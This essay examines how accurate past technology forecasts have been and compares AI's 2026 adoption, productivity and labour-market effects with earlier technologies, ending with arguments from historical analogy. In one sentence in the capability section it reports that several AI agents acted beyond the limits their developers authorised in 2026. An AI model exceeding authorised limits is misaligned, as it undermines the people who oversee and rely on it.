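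*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright scored the forecasts. Eight experts separately rated each one from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the forecast had not happened yet but might, a 4 that it was wrong, and a 5 that it was absurd. Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

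About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and various uses of lasers. The worst-rated were two versions of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap ground-based missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. They called the 25 "less likely" innovations on a shorter list even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have thought each item on the main list more than 83 percent likely, so they were hugely overconfident. Untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to fairly hard quiz questions are usually right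 70 to 80 percent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did write that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with the list's title.

Albright also divided the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with about 50 percent or less in every other field. He thought this was because computing equipment was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

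Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts mostly depended on machines getting faster and cheaper, and price trends are a good guide only to forecasts of that kind. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who missed every one of their deadlines for computers, were predicting advances that required methods nobody had yet invented.

### When late counts as right

Albright's experts treated a late forecast as a failure. If all eight rated an item "not yet", its average was 3 and it did not pass. One item was recoverable boosters for economical space launches. NASA recovered the Space Shuttle's boosters from the sea and reused them in the 1980s, but the Shuttle was never cheap to fly. SpaceX first reused the main booster of an orbital rocket in 2017 and has since cut the price of launches. A panel that accepted late successes would give this item a better score now than in 2002, and the list's overall score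 could only rise over time.

Raising Albright's pass mark to 3 would not correct for this, because a forecast also averages 3 when four experts rate it "good" and four rate it "simply wrong", even though none of them thinks it is late.

A collection's score can depend heavily on whether late successes count. Alan Turing, Leon Dostert, Simon and Newell made eight dated forecasts about thinking machines between 1950 and 1965. None came true on time, so their score is zero, but four came true late, which raises the score to 50 percent if late successes count.

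A scoring rule with no limit on lateness would excuse forecasts that should count as failures. In 1961 the economist Paul Samuelson projected in his textbook that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one as early as 1984, or by 1997. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, describes how he kept moving the date later in new editions. By 1980 it was 2002 to 2012. Under such a rule, his forecast could have been called early rather than wrong until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. A fair scorer would count late successes separately and record how late each one was.

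### Two more studies, and why the scores are hard to compare

Shannon Fye and colleagues scored hundreds of published technology forecasts in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). Of the nine forecast features they tested, only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasters who extrapolated from data were best at predicting when something would happen, while panels of experts were best at predicting whether it would. Forecasters were about as likely to expect a technology too late as too early.

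In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti asked experts to judge, from published information, how far forecasts made in the 1990s about armies' weapons and equipment in 2020 had come true. Accuracy was high overall, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons. Fye's group likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Three studies with different samples therefore found that forecasters did best on computing.

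Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent from two studies that he knew only from their abstracts. The higher figure is almost certainly from Kott and Perconti's study of military forecasts, and the lower one from Fye's. The military forecasts may have been easier, so the gap does not show that soldiers' forecasts are twice as good as other people's.

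Muehlhauser considers this the main difficulty with such scores, besides the vague wording and missing probabilities discussed in the first section. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, he points out that anyone can get a high score by predicting that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. To measure forecasters' skill, a researcher would need a baseline, such as a poll of educated people on the same questions at the time, or a simple extension of the existing trend. Hardly any of the old forecasting exercises have such a baseline.

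The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his long study of political experts by giving them fixed answers to choose from. If a country's borders could expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess would be right a third of the time, so he could compare the experts' accuracy with that rate. Nobody can calculate such a rate for an open-ended prediction, such as that satellites will broadcast to homes.

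Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could tell, the people who ran even the best-known exercises never went back to check the forecasts. He couldn't learn much about which methods work either, because nobody had assigned methods to forecasters at random. He commissioned researchers who had worked on Fye's study to do a new study of long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from for many of the same reasons.

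### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics replied that long-range forecasts are usually worthless, so he asked the research firm Arb to check the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and excluded their fiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

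The counts below cover predictions for at least 30 years ahead. The first percentage, which Karnofsky uses, excludes ambiguous cases and near misses, and the second counts them as failures.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving those out | Correct, counting those as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
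| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Karnofsky thinks even casual guesses were right often enough that people should take today's more careful forecasts about AI seriously.

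The software engineer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He worked through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that most of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of the three futurists he could score, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 percent of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

The two men mostly judged different people, since only Kurzweil appears in both accounts, and they used different standards. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, but the last column of the table shows that this explains only a small part of the gap. He also refused to score statements that could hardly have been wrong. Arb marked as correct a remark that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, which Luu does not consider a prediction.

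Arb's scorers also had to decide what the writers meant. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, presumably because of autopilots, but agreed to call it ambiguous after a reader objected that no central computer flies the world's planes.

Kurzweil's predictions are the best test of the dispute because several people have scored them. His business partner, Peter Diamandis, claimed that 86 percent of them had come true. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct.

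To assess Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, Karnofsky relied on volunteers' ratings collected by Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher. Of all the votes, 12 percent were "true" and 52 percent were "false". Luu objected to pooling the votes this way. If seven of eight raters reject every prediction and the eighth always votes "true", then 12.5 percent of the votes are still "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 counted as true.

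His objection is sound, but his own method is also biased, because averaging pulls both high and low ratings towards the middle. By the same averages, only 32 predictions, or about 30 percent, were plainly false. The volunteers had disagreed about most of the rest or thought them partly right. Kurzweil did badly by either method, but neither 3 nor 12 percent is a reliable measure of how often he was right.

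Karnofsky wanted to show that forecasts like his own deserve attention, and Luu accuses him of repeatedly rounding results up. Luu contrasts the futurists with a few better forecasters, but he admits that he picked them from memory. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of his nine predictions right, but he was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

Luu's scores are more useful to someone planning for a particular year, because he asks whether each forecast came true as written. Karnofsky's are more useful to someone deciding whether a distant possibility is worth studying. They don't show that AI forecasts are reliable, and he doesn't claim they do.

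### Experts who said it would not happen

These collections mostly contain predictions that something would happen, so they cannot show how often people wrongly predicted that something would not. Famous dismissals are as biased a sample as famous promises, but a few well-documented ones show how experts can make this mistake.

In February 1879 William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a London audience that the "subdivision" of the electric light was "an absolute ignis fatuus", meaning an illusory goal. By subdivision he meant dividing the current among many small lamps, as a house would need, instead of powering one very bright arc lamp. He had calculated that the total light would fall steeply as engineers added lamps.

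The calculation was reasonable for the lamps of the time, which had low resistance and needed large currents. Edison used thin filaments with high resistance. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm needs 10 amperes, while one with 100 ohms needs only 1 ampere at a higher voltage. The heat lost in the supply wires depends on the square of the current, so the second lamp wastes a hundredth as much in the same wires. Preece saw Edison's system in Paris in 1881 and accepted that Edison had solved the problem.

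Around 1951 the mathematician Douglas Hartree told Vivian Bowden, who was trying to sell computers for the British firm Ferranti, that three machines, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. The wording is Bowden's recollection, published in 1970. Hartree was thinking of scientific calculations and did not foresee payrolls or airline bookings. In 1968 the electronics company RCA, which was in the computer business, predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. By 1989 it already had about 45 million, most of them small machines of a kind that did not exist in 1968.

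In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, who helped invent the Ethernet networking system, predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996 from overload. It did not, and in 1997 he blended a copy of the column with liquid and swallowed it in front of an audience.

The astronomer Clifford Stoll was only partly wrong in his *Newsweek* article of February 1995. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and Amazon opened a few months later. But he also wrote that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and the classroom trials have so far supported that claim.

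Luu thinks that good forecasters usually know their subject in depth, while the futurists picked up theirs from conversation. Preece, Hartree and Metcalfe don't fit that view well, since few people knew more about lamps, computers or networks. Luu himself mentions Steve Ballmer, the head of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Each of these experts understood the current machine very well and assumed that its limits or its customers would stay the same. Expertise may therefore help more with extending a trend than with judging what someone else is about to invent. The economist Nathan Rosenberg similarly observes in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* that people who saw the first telephones, radios and lasers often failed to imagine what they would be used for.

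### Scoring forecasts about AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, going back to Turing's. More than a third gave a date about 15 to 25 years away, whatever year the prediction was made. This suggests that many people chose an interval that felt comfortable instead of reasoning from evidence about AI.

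People often cite the paper for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs'. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, later traced this finding to a mistake in reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The collection is now a historical record, because nearly all its predictions predate the methods behind current systems.

More recent forecasts have been about specific, measurable steps. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts on 69 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, these errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias.

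About 70 percent of the forecasts beat a blind guess that treated every value in the range as equally likely. But their average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site, on a scale where such a guess scores zero. Prieto warns that some questions had little to do with AI. For example, one measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

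The Forecasting Research Institute has since found larger errors in the same direction on benchmarks. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts typically expected a computer to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its current panel had substantially underestimated recent progress on benchmarks.

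Recent benchmark forecasts have not followed the old pattern of AI researchers promising too much too soon. That does not mean longer-range forecasts are also too cautious, because a system can pass a test years before it is useful at work, and Turing and Simon both predicted abilities much broader than any one test measures.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes forecasts for the following twelve months and later grades them in public. Its record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half. The authors do the grading themselves, but they set the wording and deadlines beforehand and do not change them. Fewer than half the forecasts were fully right even though they looked only a year ahead, perhaps because the authors deliberately choose events that are not obvious.

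### Machines, dates and consequences

In the scored lists, forecasters did best at predicting the direction of change, especially in computing, where costs were falling. They did much worse on dates. Fye's group found that some predicted dates were too early and others too late, and recent benchmark forecasts underestimated the speed of progress. Readers therefore can't correct a predicted date for a new technology just by adding twenty years.

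Forecasts about what people would do with the machines seem to have been even worse. Arb labelled each prediction as either purely about what a technology could do or also about its effects on the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for the purely technical ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the record on social and economic effects.

| Writer | Correct on what technology could do | Correct on its economic or cultural effects |
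|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse at predicting effects. The counts for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and scoring a claim about culture takes more judgement than scoring one about rockets. But the difference is plausible, because a forecaster who is right about a machine still has to guess how millions of people will respond to it. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become much cheaper, but concluded that families would have many at home. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but did not foresee that they would give people a reason to have no home line.

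## Adoption, productivity and employment data: AI on the same measures

By mid-2026, 45 percent of employed Americans used AI for work, and AI systems were passing tests they had failed a year or less before. Yet unemployment was close to 4 percent, and productivity was growing at a good but not exceptional rate.

### Choosing a starting year

Esposito and Zhang compare how quickly people took up electricity, personal computers, the internet and generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, pictures or computer code). They count from the "first usable product" of each technology. They date electricity from the 1896 transmission line between Niagara Falls and Buffalo, personal computers from the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, the internet from its commercial opening in 1995, and generative AI from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in February 2019.

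| Technology | What the figure measures | Share | Years since first usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Electric motors' share of factory power | About 10% in 1904 | 8 |
| Personal computer | Employed adults using a computer at work | 25% in 1984, 46% in 1993 | 7 and 16 |
| Internet | Employed adults using it at work | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | Employed adults using it for their job | 33% in mid-2024, 45% in spring 2026 | 5 and 7 |
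| AI of any kind | Businesses with employees that use it for any purpose | 24% in October 2026 | Nearly 8 |

By this measure, American workers adopted AI about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the personal computer. At home, AI and the internet both reached roughly four in ten people or households after five or six years, while personal computers took 22 years and electric service took 26.

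The comparison with motors is the weakest, because the motor figure measures how much factories used electricity, while the AI figure measures only whether people use AI. A factory that ran one machine in ten by electricity added little to the motor figure, but a clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy one letter counts as much in the AI figure as a programmer who uses AI all day. The share of all office work that AI does would be a fairer comparison, but it is much harder to measure.

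The comparison between AI and the personal computer also depends on the starting year. Esposito and Zhang also date an earlier breakthrough and a later product that became the mass standard for each technology, so the comparison can be repeated from those dates.

| Count from | Computer: years to 46% of workers | AI: years to 45% of workers | Computer's time as a multiple of AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
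| Breakthrough: microprocessor (1971), AlexNet image recognition (2012) | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| First usable product: Apple II (1977), GPT-2 (2019) | 16 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Mass standard: IBM PC (1981), ChatGPT (2022) | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

AI is faster in every row, but the margin more than doubles from the first row to the last. GPT-2 is a questionable match for the Apple II, because shops sold the Apple II to the public, while hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2 at work. If ChatGPT is the better match, AI took three and a half years to get as far as the personal computer did in sixteen.

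AI spread quickly partly because people had already spent decades installing computers and networks, an advantage that none of the other technologies had. Most office workers in 2022 already had a computer and an internet connection, so they could try ChatGPT by opening a web page. A manufacturer who wanted electric motors in 1900 needed wiring, a supply of current and often a new building.

### Why workers are ahead of their employers

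The Census Bureau asks American businesses with employees whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they used it to produce goods or services, and by October 2025 the share was 10 percent. The next month the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to 17 percent. Use then rose fairly quickly, reaching 24 percent by October 2026. The 3.7 and 24 percent figures come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in adoption.

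A worker can start using a chatbot in a few minutes, possibly without her manager ever knowing. A firm that adopts one has to decide which customer records it can share outside the company, who will check the output and who is responsible for errors. It may also have to redesign the jobs that come before and after the one it wants to speed up.

Some of the gap arises because the survey counts every firm equally, whether it is a café or a bank. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 workers each and one office with 110. If 90 of the office's workers use AI and nobody else in the town's firms does, then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 45 percent of the workers do.

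Firms' use of AI fits the old pattern of slow diffusion better than individuals' use does. But reaching 24 percent in nearly eight years is not obviously slow by historical standards, and if ChatGPT is the right starting point, it took only four years.

### Productivity in the national figures

American labour productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9 percent over the three months and 2.1 percent over twelve months. Quarterly figures also change a good deal when revised. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics released the third-quarter figures, it raised the second quarter's annual rate from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent.

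Longer averages are more reliable. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 but still below the 2.8 percent between 1995 and 2004, the best decade of the computer era.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with much of this. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* reports revised annual productivity growth of 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Productivity grew fastest when only about a third of workers and few firms used AI, and growth slowed as more of them adopted it. Growth might have slowed further without AI, and the pandemic had distorted the figures at the start of the period. As with electricity in 1910, the national figures cannot show whether a large gain is coming.

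The same release put labour's share of output, the part that goes to workers, at 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots could have affected it.

### From lines of code to software that people use

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal data to identify when each developer started using AI. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 a developer with no visible AI use might well have been using it privately.

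The study covers three generations of coding tools. The first, autocomplete, suggests the next few lines, the second writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and the newest, agents, work on a task independently. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of the work | Output as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
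| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The often-quoted increase of 180 percent in coding activity is the one for commits. Releases rose by only 30 percent.

Demirer and his colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs matter equally, a simple version of the calculation is:

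output = [½ × (code)⁻³ + ½ × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

With both inputs at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and an unlimited amount raises it only to about 1.26, because people can review no more than before. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights give a ceiling. To get past it, AI would have to speed up the later stages or take them over, and the newer tools have begun to do some of this.

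Because released software may go unused, the researchers also counted new apps in four online marketplaces and measured how much people used them. From mid-2025 the number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and it is not possible to tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where some of the largest gains may be.

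*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that public development activity on GitHub rose in 99 percent of 184 economies, but does not claim that coding agents caused the increase or that the increase produced more usable software. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of only 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers, even though beginners used AI for more of their code.

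A large gain at one stage of the work has so far produced a much smaller gain in the whole process, as happened in the early decades of factory electrification. But programmers have changed how they work within about four years, and the effect on software releases has grown with each generation of tools, from 10 percent with autocomplete alone to 30 percent with all three generations combined.

### Low unemployment, little hiring

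The Ad Hoc Committee of 1964 could point to high unemployment, but the American rate in October 2026 was 4.1 percent and had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent since March, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). New weekly claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in late November, the fewest since May 1969. ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) quotes an economist who distrusts figures from the week of Thanksgiving, but claims had been low all year.

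Companies do say they are replacing people with AI. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 job cuts that American employers blamed on AI in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of all the cuts they announced, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Only 1,265 of them came in October. Most lost jobs never appear in such announcements. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people a month, so the cuts blamed on AI came to less than 1 percent of the total. An employer may also blame AI to avoid telling investors that sales are falling.

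A survey that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published on 1 December is more useful because it includes firms that do not use AI. It covered more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Over the previous year, 11 percent of the firms that used AI had reduced their staff, compared with 12 percent of those that did not. Of the firms that had made cuts, 9 percent said AI had played an important part. Averages like these can hide heavy job losses in one trade, as they did when dial telephones replaced operators. Goldman Sachs estimates that employment in American call centres is 39 percent below its earlier trend.

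Benefit claims also leave out anyone who has never had a job. ETV Bharat describes a labour market in which employers dismiss few people and hire few, which is hardest on those looking for their first job.

### The missing young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

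That 19 percent is a difference between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed occupations and 100 in others, but ten of the would-be programmers become nurses instead, the numbers are 90 and 110. The exposed group is now 18 percent smaller than the other, although everyone has a job. Some of the real gap may come from such shifts between occupations. The young women who became typists when their city's telephone exchange switched to dialling would have created a similar gap.

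The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* reports that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Rates rose quickly from March 2022, and technology companies, which had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, stopped. That would explain when the trouble started, but it less easily explains why the gap has kept widening.

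Remote work is another possible explanation. Language models can very often help with work that people can do at home on a computer, so both explanations apply to many of the same occupations. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company got more comments on their code when they worked close to their teammates, and that junior engineers benefited most. A manager whose team works from home may therefore prefer to hire someone who already knows the job.

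Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at jobs that fit only one of them. If remote work is the cause, young workers should also be losing ground in jobs that can be done from home but that AI does badly. If AI is the cause, they should be losing ground in AI-exposed jobs that have to be done in the office, and the losses should grow as the programs improve. The steady widening favours AI, since the main shift to remote work happened in 2020, but both may have contributed. The OECD's survey of employers gives some independent support to the AI explanation. Among employers that gave AI any role in their staff cuts, 47 percent said inexperienced staff had suffered more and 9 percent said the opposite. However, those 47 percent amount to only 1.7 percent of all firms using AI.

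Esposito and Zhang examined 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that those more exposed to language models had not created noticeably fewer jobs or lost noticeably more than the others. They also cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who used Danish records to rule out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

These results exclude a sudden collapse but not a slow decline. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent if it arrived all at once, which everyone would notice. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would fall by at most 0.23 percent before recovering. That change would be too small to see in payroll data, so the results fit both a modest effect and none at all. The recovery depends on new products creating new work, at a rate the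 model assumes. Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to train AI systems, so they have a stake in the subject.

### Capability, and AI that does AI research

AI has improved at a pace with little precedent in the earlier cases. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI system at the time scored about 0.5 percent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. The best score on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 percent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, on a corrected set of 43 problems. The unemployment rate moved by no more than 0.2 percentage points from March to September 2026.

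Test scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Test designers choose problems just beyond what current systems can solve, so a moderate improvement can raise a score from almost zero to almost full marks. A national economy has no comparable threshold, because different trades adopt a tool at different times. But a gap this wide also fits what Demirer and his colleagues found in software, since a test measures one step of a job and output depends on every step.

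In 2026 several AI agents also acted outside the limits their developers had authorised, a hazard for which motors and mainframes offer little guide.

AI could depart most clearly from the old pattern by speeding up its own development, which electric motors never did. The developers' evidence on this is self-reported. In September 2026 OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", able to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to ratings made by its own models. It also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If both of Anthropic's findings are right, AI research in 2026 resembled the rest of software,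 where machines did much more of the work but the finished product arrived only somewhat sooner.

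## Reasoning by analogy: what past errors can and cannot show about AI

The figures for 2026 fit several different futures, so many people argue about AI from the history of older technologies. The more careful ones point out that, for more than a century, well-informed people predicted that some new machine would soon bring abundance, mass unemployment, nervous collapse or artificial minds. Most of the predicted upheavals that anyone could check never came, or came decades late and in a milder form. The forecasters' reasons looked good at the time, as those of today's forecasters do. They conclude that similar predictions about AI should get a low probability at first, and a higher one only if there is strong evidence about AI itself.

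The argument is most reassuring about jobs. Eminent people signed the 1964 memorandum on cybernation and backed it with recent statistics, yet American unemployment fell below 4 percent within two years. In 2026, commentators who recall that scare can add that unemployment is again close to 4 percent.

This is good advice about where to start, but it is weaker as a conclusion, because the evidence about AI may be strong and people disagree about which past cases resemble AI.

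### The normal technology thesis

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. In calling AI normal, they mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, that its largest effects will take decades, and that governments can manage it without drastic measures. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probability for it.

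They count failed predictions and also explain why change is slow. Researchers invent a method, companies build it into products, some people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applied these stages to programming. Language models were the invention and coding agents were the product. Programmers have begun to adopt the agents, but he thinks the last stage, in which companies might, for example, write their own software instead of buying it, has hardly started. He expects this reorganisation to take decades, as it did when factory owners reorganised their buildings around electric motors.

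Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since clarified and qualified their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They were also wary of readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since a single product should not change anyone's mind about the next few decades.

The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI quickly improves far beyond human ability. In a more important change, Narayanan said in his 2026 lecture that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards such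 self-improvement. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

The new condition makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. Many of its critics would agree that change will be gradual if no break occurs. They disagree about whether one will occur, and the history of factory motors has little bearing on that.

### Six cases or sixty

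The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that seems to turn a record of past cases into a probability. If an outcome has occurred *k* times in *n* cases:

probability that it occurs in the next case = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible rate of catastrophe, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely before looking at any cases. Each case without a catastrophe counts more against high rates than against low ones. If new technologies have caused no catastrophe in 6 cases, the rule gives a 1 in 8 probability of a catastrophe in the next case. After 60 cases without one, the probability is 1 in 62.

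The number of past cases depends on how they are counted. Someone who counts one per technology, from the steam engine to the internet, might arrive at six. Someone who counts each warning separately, including nervous exhaustion, overhead wires, radio addiction, automation, government databanks and the year 2000 fault, could arrive at sixty. The second person would think AI almost eight times less likely to cause a catastrophe than the first would, despite knowing nothing more about AI.

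Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and many of these are not. If ten writers warned between 1955 and 1965 that computers would soon take everyone's job, and all ten were wrong because computers could then do so little, their failures are closer to one case than to ten. Forecasts of harm that people then prevented, such as some of those about the year 2000 bug, should not count as harmless cases.

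Even 1 in 8 is not an estimate of the danger from AI, because with only six cases the result still depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption. With no cases at all, the rule gives a probability of one half, and hardly anyone would start by thinking a new technology was as likely as not to cause a catastrophe.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, looked at major changes from the invention of writing to the internet and found no true singularity, by which he means a break that makes existing laws and institutions useless. But his list includes nuclear weapons, which he says created a risk to civilisation that treaties and deterrence have so far contained. Someone who thinks AI is more like nuclear weapons than like electric motors has little reason to be reassured by eighty years without a nuclear war.

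People also have to decide which old technologies turned out well. A reader argued in a comment in the online magazine Transformer that we accept earlier inventions because we grew up with them, not because humanity decided they were good. That is a reasonable warning about cars or social media, but it is harder to apply to a forecast with a number in it, such as mass unemployment by a certain year.

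### How much an alarm should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how much a warning is worth. Suppose that 5 percent of new technologies are truly dangerous and that people raise the alarm about 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The effect of an alarm then depends on how often people raise one about a harmless technology:

probability of danger after an alarm = (0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × false-alarm rate)

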